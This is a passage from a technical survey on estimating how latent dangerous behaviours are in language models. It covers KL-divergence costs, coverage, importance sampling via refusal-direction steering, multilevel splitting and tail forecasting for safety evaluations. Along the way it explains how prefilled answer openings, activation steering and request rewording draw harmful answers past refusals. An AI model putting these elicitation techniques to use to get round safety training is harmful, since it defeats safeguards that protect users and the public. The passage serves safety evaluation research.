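The formula multiplies q(y), so an output whose base probability is exactly zero stays at zero. Standard models give every text some probability, so in theory this limit excludes almost nothing. Li and Liu propose a practical substitute, accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can produce within a finite budget of samples, training and divergence. They present it as a diagnostic idea with no unique estimator, so it doesn't set a number of nats beyond which a behaviour is out of reach.

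### Why real training costs more than the minimum

The minimum applies only if training changes nothing except the balance between success and failure, and real fine-tuning changes much else. Suppose developers teach a model to open every answer with a polite phrase that had a probability of one in 100,000 under the base model. That phrase alone adds 11.5 nats, more than the 9.21 needed to make a one-in-10,000 behaviour certain. Small changes also add up, because the divergence of a whole output is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A shift of 0.05 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens.

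Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at where such shifts occur. They had assistant models answer 1,000 questions and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token of the answers. On average, 77.7 per cent of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were among its top three. In the three pairs of models they compared, the tokens whose rank had shifted most made up only 5 to 7 per cent of the total. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or words used in refusals, such as "cannot". The divergence between the models shrank as the answer went on.

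*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared 17 models on 24 linguistic features. Instruction-tuned models used some features of discourse and structure far more often than the baseline, but used complex punctuation and varied syntax only 3.2 to 23.2 per cent as often. These changes in style add to the measured divergence but have little to do with whether a model can write an exploit.

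How far training moves a model also depends on the method. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used supervised fine-tuning for some versions and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty for others. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had moved the model much less. They think this is because reinforcement learning reweights the model's own outputs, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards answers from elsewhere, which may be correct but worded in ways the model would rarely produce.

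One test of that explanation used a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary set of correct labels moved the classifier far from its original behaviour. Fine-tuning on the correct labels nearest to its existing behaviour preserved its earlier skills better than reinforcement learning did. What the model learned to output therefore mattered more than whether it was trained by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

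Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the nearest fully successful distribution that the model can represent. Other work gives reasons to doubt that this happens in practice. In an experiment small enough to calculate exactly, Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, which passed if the first token matched the last. The base model passed about 35 per cent of the time, so the minimum KL divergence needed to make passing certain was 1.05 nats. He trained a simpler model in which each token depended only on the one before, so the last token could not depend directly on the first. Once β was small enough, the model put 97 per cent of its probability on a single sequence, the same token three times. Making a sequence certain requires 3.3 nats if it has the average base probability of one in 27, which is about three times the minimum.

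A model that can condition on every earlier token doesn't have that handicap, but Dymetman found that training could still collapse in this way after he removed it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about the KL penalty. The penalty must be weak for the model to improve much, but a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, so neither noise nor a badly designed network explains the effect.

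A measured divergence is therefore an upper bound on the minimum KL divergence needed to reach the trained model's success rate. It also gives a lower bound on p, though this is often too low to be useful. If a fine-tuned model always shows a behaviour and its KL divergence from the base model is 50 nats, p was at least e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually report KL averaged over a set of prompts. At that point the simple correspondence with success probability breaks down. Consider two models:

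- Model 1 has a success probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 10⁻¹² on the other half. Its mean cost of certainty is 14.2 nats.
- Model 2 has a success probability of 10⁻⁴ on every prompt. Its mean cost is 9.2 nats.

With 1,000 samples per prompt, model 1 produces the behaviour on about 50 per cent of prompts and model 2 on about 10 per cent. Mean KL is lower for model 2, so it ranks the models in the wrong order for anyone with that sampling budget.

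Model 1's mean cost depends heavily on the prompts where it almost never succeeds. If its success probability on those prompts were 10⁻²⁴ instead of 10⁻¹², its mean cost would nearly double to 28 nats, although someone drawing 1,000 samples, or even a billion, would be unlikely to notice the difference. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.25 for model 1 and 0.0001 for model 2. This ranks the models correctly at 1,000 samples per prompt but not at 100,000, where model 2 succeeds on nearly every prompt and model 1 still succeeds on only half. Their success rates are equal at about 7,000 samples per prompt. As *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) notes, the expected result with more than one sample depends on how success is spread over the prompts.

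The comparison also depends on the target. Suppose an actor wants the behaviour on only half of all attempts, averaged over prompts. For model 1, the smallest mean KL divergence that achieves this is about 0.35 nats, which comes from making the behaviour almost certain on the easy prompts and leaving the others alone. Model 2 needs 3.91 nats. The order of the two models has reversed because the actor no longer has to raise the probability on prompts where the behaviour is almost impossible.

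### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the average with the whole distribution. For a distribution π of good responses and a model q, they define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability, for a prompt x and a response y drawn from π, that π(y | x)/q(y | x) ≥ N.

The coverage profile at N is the share of good responses to which the model q gives less than about 1/N of the probability they have under π, so a higher value means worse coverage. It measures how often the ratio π/q exceeds the threshold N, while KL(π ‖ q) is the mean of the logarithm of that ratio under π.

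If π is the base model conditioned on success, the ratio at each prompt is 1/p, and Cov_N is the share of prompts where p is 1/N or less. At N = 1,000, Cov_N is 0.5 for model 1 and 1 for model 2. At N = 100,000, it is 0.5 for model 1 and 0 for model 2. Cov_N therefore ranks the models correctly at both budgets, but it makes the threshold look sharper than it is, since model 2 succeeds on a tenth of prompts with 1,000 samples.

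Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is sufficient for best-of-N sampling to do nearly as well as π. They also prove that it is necessary in a worst-case sense. For any model with poor coverage, there is some pass/fail task on which best-of-N falls short. A low KL guarantees good coverage too, through the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL(π ‖ q) / log(N/e),

but the guarantee can be extremely pessimistic. Applied to model 2, it calls for about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt to bring the missed share down to 10 per cent. About 23,000 are enough for a 90 per cent chance of success.

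To compare the two measures, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, 90 per cent of the graphs followed one rule for choosing among the valid paths and 10 per cent followed the opposite rule, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. KL fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model was fitting the common kind of graph better and the rare kind worse. KL and coverage predicted pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples succeeds, about equally well when N was small. When N was large, coverage was the better predictor, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one to sample from.

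A second experiment varied the path length, using graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. KL at the end of training grew in proportion to the length, while coverage stayed the same. In 5 per cent of the graphs, the choices at half the layers followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. If the model guesses between two options, each such choice adds 0.69 nats, so KL grows with path length. But these graphs can lower coverage by at most 5 percentage points, however badly the model does on them.

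The "coverage principle" of the title is a claim about pretraining. If a model gives a text in its training data less than 1/N of its true probability, the next-token prediction loss on that text is at least log N higher than it would be at the true probability. A model that does this often cannot be the one that fits the data best. Chen and colleagues show that coverage therefore improves faster with more data than KL does, and avoids KL's dependence on the length of the text. The main theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data distribution exactly.

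The principle gives limited reason for reassurance or alarm about dangerous behaviours, because it concerns coverage of the pretraining data. If the data contain a correct response 10 per cent of the time, the error for the task can be up to ten times the error for the data as a whole. For a behaviour that occurs one time in a million in the data, the multiplier is a million, so the guarantee is useless unless the model's coverage is almost perfect.

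Chen and colleagues also point out that neither KL nor coverage can be estimated in general when π is the true distribution of human text, since nobody knows its probabilities. The KL divergence needed to make a behaviour reliable does not have this problem, because the base model and the judge define both distributions. The only difficulty is that p may be very small.

### Distance is not effort

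The main objection to measuring danger by the KL divergence needed to make a behaviour reliable is that it doesn't measure the time, money, skill and access an attacker would need. An attacker may need very little of any of these to cause a large shift in a model's outputs.

Lin and colleagues gave base models a fixed prompt containing short instructions and three worked examples. On 1,000 test requests, the prompted base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or surpassed the fine-tuned versions. Anyone can copy such a prompt in seconds. *Nudging* (2024) describes another method, which inserts a few tokens as a base model writes, at points where its output would probably differ from that of its assistant version. This makes the base model behave much like the assistant.

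The arithmetic of a prefix explains how so little text can do so much. One way for a model to show a behaviour is to write a helpful opening z and then continue successfully. If the judge accepts outputs that begin this way, then

log(1/p) ≤ log(1/probability of z) + log(1/success probability after z).

Suppose z is five tokens long, the base model gives each token a probability of one in 1,000, and success is almost certain once all five are in place. If the model has no other likely route to the behaviour, p is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the KL divergence needed to make the behaviour reliable is about 34.5 nats. Best-of-N sampling would need about 10¹⁵ attempts, but a person who knows z can type it. Description-length measures better reflect this person's situation, because they count the information somebody has to supply to the model.

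Finding the opening may still be hard for someone who doesn't know it. Making a behaviour reliable can also take a lot of effort when the KL divergence is low. At p = 10⁻⁴ the divergence is 9.21 nats whether or not anybody can recognise a success, because conditioning on the behaviour assumes that successes can be identified. An attacker can test 10,000 candidate exploits, but 10,000 laboratory protocols are of little use without a way to tell which works.

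## Estimating very small probabilities

Making a behaviour certain at a given prompt takes −log p nats, where p is the model's probability of producing it, so measuring how latent the behaviour is requires an estimate of p. A few hundred samples are enough when p is one in a hundred, but ordinary sampling is impractical when p is one in a billion. For such small probabilities, researchers use methods from physics and engineering that rest on extra assumptions.

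### What plain sampling can establish

The obvious way to estimate a small probability p is to draw n outputs, judge each one and divide the number of successes by n. The number of samples needed to see one success grows as 1/p (*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, 2026). One success gives only a rough estimate, because the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of successes. Ten expected successes give an error of about 32 per cent, and a hundred give about 10 per cent. For p = 10⁻⁵, these require one million and ten million samples respectively. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of around a million samples for an event this rare.

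Often none of the n samples shows the behaviour. If each sample shows it with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. An evaluator can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below about 3/n. After ten thousand samples without the behaviour, p could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴, and ruling out a p of one in a million takes about three million such samples.

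Estimating small probabilities by repeated attempts is expensive when the tasks are long. Twelve failed attempts at a network like Zero Energy rule out only success rates above about 22 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 failures, which would cost about half a million dollars if each attempt cost $168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run.

Small samples can also rank models' safety in the wrong order. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained assistants without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, which gives a single answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9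 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but not after 1,000 samples per request. Even 10,000 samples leave a wide margin of error for p. If ten are harmful, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

### When the judge errs more often than the behaviour occurs

Suppose a judge correctly accepts a share s of real successes and wrongly accepts a share e of everything else. The share of outputs that it accepts is then

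f = p × s + (1 − p) × e.

Suppose p = 10⁻⁵, the judge's false-positive rate e is 10⁻³, and the judge never misses a success. In a million samples it accepts about 1,010 outputs, of which only ten, or about 1 per cent, show the behaviour. An evaluator who trusted the count would estimate p about a hundred times too high, and would calculate −ln p as 6.9 nats instead of 11.5.

In principle one can correct for this, since p = (f − e)/(s − e), but a 1 per cent uncertainty in e is as large as p. Measuring e that precisely takes about 10,000 observed false positives, which requires about ten million known failures. Rechecking the accepted outputs with a better method is usually easier, although this is practical for a thousand candidate exploits but not for a thousand laboratory protocols.

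Missed successes distort the estimate far less. A judge that misses half of them halves the estimate, an error of only 0.7 nats. It therefore makes sense to use a strict judge for rare behaviours, even though it will miss some successes.

Angell and colleagues graded answers with a small language model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose. It gave grades from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. They list errors by such judges as a limitation but do not measure them. Some of their estimates are very small, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹². Nobody could show that the judge's false-positive rate is that low, so the figure estimates how often the judge would grade an answer as harmful, which may differ greatly from how often an answer is harmful.

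### Scoring a string instead of sampling answers

One way to avoid the cost of sampling is to choose a text in advance and calculate its probability. Jones and colleagues compared three stand-ins for the probability that a model gives useful dangerous instructions:

- the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information;
- the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it;
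- the share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere.

Scoring the fixed sentence or the key word involves no sampling noise, so a value of 10⁻³⁰ is as easy to obtain as 0.1. The two measures can differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose the opening of the sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the key word 0.3 after that opening, and the rest of the sentence 0.01. The whole sentence then has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the key-word measure is 0.3.

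The key-word measure is appropriate when an attacker can write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. Some companies don't allow this with their assistants, but it is always possible with a base model, which only continues text. The measure shows whether the model would supply the missing fact, but doesn't account for how rarely it would begin such a sentence on its own.

Sampling whole answers comes closest to measuring the quantity of interest but takes the most compute. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per query, and 500 for some substances, across 10,000 queries, which makes at least a million answers for only one assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 100 answers, the smallest estimate above zero is 0.01, so this method cannot measure the small probabilities that string scoring gives directly.

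String scoring also works only when the evaluator can write down the text of the behaviour in advance. This is possible for the name of an ingredient, but not for an exploit that nobody has found yet.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by drawing samples from a different distribution, where the event is common, and then correcting for the change. This second distribution is the proposal. Let q(y) be the probability of an output under the model being tested, g(y) its probability under the proposal, and J(y) the judge's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The estimate from n outputs drawn from the proposal is

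estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ J(yᵢ) × q(yᵢ)/g(yᵢ).

An output's weight is the ratio q/g, so an output that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the tested model does has a weight of 1/1,000. On average, the weights exactly cancel the difference in frequency, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every successful output the tested model can.

For example, suppose p is 10⁻⁴ and the proposal succeeds half the time, raising the probability of every successful output by the same factor. Each success then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples will succeed, and the estimate will typically be within 4 or 5 per cent of the true value. Plain sampling would need about five million samples for the same precision.

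The ideal proposal is the tested model conditioned on success, which is also the distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the tested model among those that always succeed. Every output drawn from it succeeds and has a weight of exactly p, so a single sample would be enough. However, sampling from it directly requires already being able to produce the behaviour at will. For other proposals, the number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the proposal. If the proposal is the tested model itself, that divergence is log(1/p), which gives 1/p samples, the same as plain sampling.

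Angell and colleagues made their proposals by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes to produce each token) in a chosen direction. For harmful requests, they chose a direction connected with refusal, and the steered model complied much more often. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but these are less like the original model's answers, so the weights vary more. Two adjustments keep the proposal closer to the original model. The proposal can mix in some of the original model's probabilities at each token, and it can switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. After the switch, the token probabilities are the same in both models and cancel out of the weight.

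The three remaining settings are the steering strength, the mixing share and the handover point. Angell and colleagues generated answers under many random combinations of these settings, kept the ones the judge counted as harmful, and weighted them to match the original model. They then chose the combination that made these weighted answers most probable, which is equivalent to finding the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and used the same proposal for all requests.

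With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, and overall they matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested two models on questions that invite flattery or made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against brute-force figures from 10,000 samples per request, and left out requests for which no sample was harmful. A request with a 10⁻⁴ probability of a harmful answer would be left out 37 per cent of the time, and estimates far below 10⁻⁴ have no independent confirmation. The number of samples probably also limits how large a saving over brute-force sampling they could demonstrate.

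False positives can inflate this estimate especially badly. Suppose the steered model refuses half the time and the original model nearly always refuses. A refusal then has a weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a real success in the example above. If the judge wrongly accepts one refusal among 500 samples, that error adds 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true value.

### How much rewording matters

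The estimates took little compute, so Angell and colleagues could compare many versions of the same request. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Qwen2.5-7B, a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated probability of zero, while one of its rewordings had 0.14. For Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst rewording.

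These are the highest of 25 estimates, so chance could have exaggerated them. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled directly from the models using the highest-scoring rewordings. Harmful answers did appear after fewer samples, which confirmed that the effect is real. When a rewording can change p a thousandfold, an evaluator's sampling budget is better used on rough estimates for many prompts than on a precise estimate for one.

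### When nobody can make the behaviour common

Steering works for refusal because the assistant can already write the harmful answer and the refusal direction is easy to find. For a capability that nobody has brought out yet, there may be no direction to steer in and no examples from which to find one. An evaluator who uses a poor proposal will almost always see no successes and estimate the probability as zero. The method is still unbiased, but only because a tiny fraction of runs would overestimate the probability by enough to balance the zeros.

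Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that earlier methods need examples of the rare event to build their proposals, and that collecting those examples can itself be a rare-event problem. They also consider scoring each partial answer by its chance of eventually succeeding. That score would be a perfect guide, but its value before the first token is p, so being able to compute it would make the method unnecessary.

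A proposal distribution can also fail while seeming to work. Suppose a model can succeed by one route with probability 10⁻⁶ and by a rarer route with probability 10⁻⁸, and the proposal almost never samples the more common one. Repeated runs will usually give estimates close to 10⁻⁸, which agree with one another but are about a hundred times too low.

Weights vary more for long outputs, because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios at all its tokens. If the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.1 nats, independently across tokens, the logarithm of the weight of a 1,000-token output has a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats. If the variation is normally distributed, 22,000 weighted samples then have an effective sample size of roughly one. This also limits the use of a fine-tuned model as a proposal for its base model. Fine-tuning may have made the behaviour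 common, but it also makes many small changes in style, which spread the weights out.

Yang and colleagues try to build a proposal without any examples. They adjust the weights of a copy of the model, guided by a smooth stand-in for the event, and hold the copy back whenever its importance weights become too uneven. They tested this in GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on more than 300 events, which had probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ and independently calculated reference values. For events defined as the appearance of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. After that training, each estimate on GPT-2 Small took 128 samples. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95 per cent of repeated estimates fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true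 value.

That is a large improvement, but the method still needs a measure that rises as the model gets closer to the event. When the event is the appearance of a token, the obvious measure is the token's own probability. Nobody has an equally good measure of how close a piece of text is to being a working exploit.

Liu and colleagues do without a proposal altogether. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, draws every token from the original model but changes where the effort goes:

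1. Start many answers to the same prompt, each with an equal share of the total weight.
2. Pause after a certain number of tokens and group the partial answers by how promising they look.
3. Copy answers in thinly populated groups and drop some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.
4. Continue writing and repeat, then add up the weights of the finished answers that succeed.

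Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look promising and together carry 2 per cent of the weight. If the method replaces them with 50 copies, each copy carries 0.04 per cent, and five successes among the copies add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however one groups the answers, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

The method uses the model's internal activations to decide which answers are promising, since these can indicate early on whether a response will be unsafe. It's an open question whether they also indicate early on that an exploit will work. The method also needs the rarity to build up gradually. If success depends on one token with a one-in-a-million probability, and everything before it looks ordinary, there is nothing to select until that token has appeared.

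### Rare prompts instead of rare outputs

The rare event can also lie in the prompt. In 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely output. They used three small pretrained transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to be useful at probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

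One form of importance sampling chooses input tokens more often if they tend to raise the target token's score, and treats each position separately. Another takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. Of the models tested, the position-by-position method did better on the smaller ones and the random walk on the larger ones.

Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target, so Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which does not need such inputs. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates the probability that an activation drawn from that distribution would make the target token score highest. The better of their two versions splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded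 activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

Wu and Hilton use the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, to show why activation extrapolation might be necessary. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But the output's probability is easy to calculate if we treat the output as random. A capability that no known prompt brings out poses a similar problem. In the experiments, however, both forms of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, which beat plain sampling.

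Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and inputs. Their first concern was how to score an estimate. Wu and Hilton had used a loss that depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but the fit uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and so gave an estimate of zero, which the correction partly hid. Parulekar and Liu's loss is finite for an estimate of zero and has a parameter that sets how much more underestimates count than overestimates.

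They also introduced a new estimator based on multilevel splitting. This writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(success) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(success, given the last level).

Nine levels, each reached from the one before with a probability of one in ten, give a total probability of 10⁻⁹, and each of the nine probabilities is easy to measure. Parulekar and Liu define the levels by how far the target token's score trails the best competing token's. They start with a population of activations, discard those furthest behind, replace them with copies of the rest, and move the copies at random without letting them fall below the current level. They repeat this until the target token has the highest score.

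The best method depended on how the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates. When it weighted them about equally, multilevel splitting had the lowest loss in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation in the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did best, because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a model might prefer errors in that direction. But the overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens, so using this method to measure depth would make the most deeply buried behaviours seem much shallower than they are.

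One weakness of multilevel splitting in this setting is that it moves through activations rather than text, so some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible input. The true values are also uncertain, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four that produce the token, which gives a relative error of about 48 per cent.

### A method that needs only the model's answers

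All the methods so far except plain sampling need access to a model's probabilities or activations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply multilevel splitting to models they can only prompt, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They use a second, openly available model to turn random numbers into prompts of about 40 tokens, most of them meaningless. Small changes in the numbers produce related prompts, so the method can keep the prompts that get the most extreme answers and try similar ones.

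The tested behaviours were extremely long answers and answers that repeat themselves endlessly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. The longest tenth of the first answers had at least 492 tokens. Among prompts whose answers reached that length, the longest tenth had at least 1,022, and repeating the step raised the threshold to 2,243. Of the prompts whose answers reached 2,243 tokens, 23.3 per cent also reached 6,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and plain sampling with the same number would be expected to find about one such answer.

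Eshra and colleagues also report results from as few as 200 evaluations, but only where at least a tenth of the prompts triggered the behaviour. In those cases, the method just counts the prompts that triggered it. They compared the full method with plain sampling in four set-ups, and the averages agreed within the margin of error. They don't claim that the method is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those in that comparison.

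The estimates depended heavily on the choice of prompts. When Eshra and colleagues switched the model that generates the prompts, the estimated probability of over-long answers from one Nvidia model fell from 54.5 to 0.93 per cent. They stress that such figures can be used to compare models under one set of prompts, but not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

Multilevel splitting suits answer length because a 2,000-token answer is measurable progress towards a 6,000-token one. A pass/fail test for a working exploit doesn't measure partial progress, so if every answer in the first batch fails, there is no basis for choosing which prompts to keep.

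### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues use a different method for prompts too rare to appear in a test. They measure p for a modest number of queries and extrapolate to the highest p expected among a much larger number.

The calculation, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, starts by converting each query's success probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

One method fits a straight line through the ten queries with the highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high on the other. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast of the score of the worst of n queries. Extreme-value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. As samples grow, the highest values from many different distributions approach one of three standard forms, and the tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, is straight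 on this scale.

Under the rule, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the depth, −log p, of the worst query by a constant factor. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁶, or 13.8 nats, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴, or 9.2 nats. If the depth keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a depth of 6.1 nats, or a p of 0.002, and the worst of a million will have a depth of 2.7 nats, or a p of about 0.065. A behaviour that looks very unlikely in a small test can therefore be easy for someone in a large population of users to elicit.

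Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using 19 dangerous substances and 100,000 generated queries for each. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would give the fixed sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and was too low 34 per cent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72 per cent of the time.

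The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent figure cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, with average errors of 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude from 1,000 queries, compared with around two for most forecasts from 100 queries.

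The errors were smaller for whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaging 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also much larger. In 75 per cent of these cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who learns from failures and changes approach breaks that assumption. They checked the forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

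Angell and colleagues made a related prediction from their importance-sampling estimates. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a p above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests and reliably predicted the risk for the remaining 70 per cent. They divided the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both parts, which would have made the prediction easier.

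### Refusal and skill

The arithmetic of sampling and judge error applies to every model, including base models, but the experimental results are less general. Angell and colleagues studied only trained assistants, and the low probabilities they found for harmful requests mostly reflect refusal. The same is true of the whole-answer tests that Jones and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their fixed-sentence tests included two base models, but the headline error rates combine base models and assistants, so they do not show how well the forecast works for base models alone. Eshra and colleagues measured runaway answers, which have little to do with refusal or skill.

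Wu and Hilton studied models that had only been pretrained, as did Parulekar and Liu. GPT-2 Small, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied, had also only been pretrained. These results come closest to estimating a base model's own probabilities, but they cover simple events, such as a token appearing. None of these papers estimates how likely a base model is to complete a difficult dangerous task, such as writing a working exploit.

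Refusal lowers the success probability by making real attempts rare, and steering can make them common again. If an assistant attempts a task in one sample out of 10,000 and succeeds in half of its attempts, a steered proposal will produce plenty of successes. Encouraging attempts doesn't help with a base model that already attempts the task every time but succeeds once in a million attempts. A good proposal for that model would have to make it more skilful, and anyone who could do that would already have brought out the capability.

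Some long tasks have checkable milestones that can serve as levels, which makes very small probabilities easier to estimate. Suppose a break-in has four stages and the model gets through each in 3 per cent of tries. It would then complete the whole task about once in 1.2 million runs. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts at each stage would see about 30 successes per stage, and could estimate the probability of completing the whole task to within about 40 per cent from these 4,000 partial runs. Each stage has to start from positions the model reached by itself, since a position set up by an expert may be easier to continue from. The estimate will also be too low if the model can sometimes succeed by a route that skips the milestones.

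## Does the base model's success rate predict what training can bring out?

An estimate of the base model's success probability, p, is most useful if it predicts what training can bring out. If it does, the higher a behaviour's p, the easier it should be to train the model to produce it reliably. The studies that test this use mathematics and programming problems rather than dangerous behaviours, because a computer can check the answers. Most of them address a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills or only amplifies skills they already have.

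### Why reinforcement learning needs an occasional success

The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. GRPO, a common version, samples a group of answers to each question and compares the reward r for each answer with the rewards for the others:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

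Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. If every answer in the group fails, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most on the hardest questions, where the model has the most to learn.

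With 16 answers per question, a group contains at least one success 15 per cent of the time if p is one in 100, and 1.6 per cent of the time if p is one in 1,000. If p is one in a million, about one group in 62,500 contains one. Reinforcement learning therefore starts by searching for a success through plain sampling, and needs as many samples to find one as plain sampling would.

The claim that p limits what reinforcement learning can bring out assumes that the reward is pass/fail, so failed answers carry no information. It also assumes that learning to answer some questions doesn't help with others, and that p was measured with the same questions and number of samples that training will use. Much of the evidence against the claim comes from experiments in which one of these assumptions is false.

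### Base models that catch up

Researchers usually test the claim with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.05. After training, it solves each of 70 problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, its score rises from 5 to 63 per cent. But with 24 or more attempts, the base model scores higher. With 256, it solves practically all the problems, while the trained model stays at 70 per cent.

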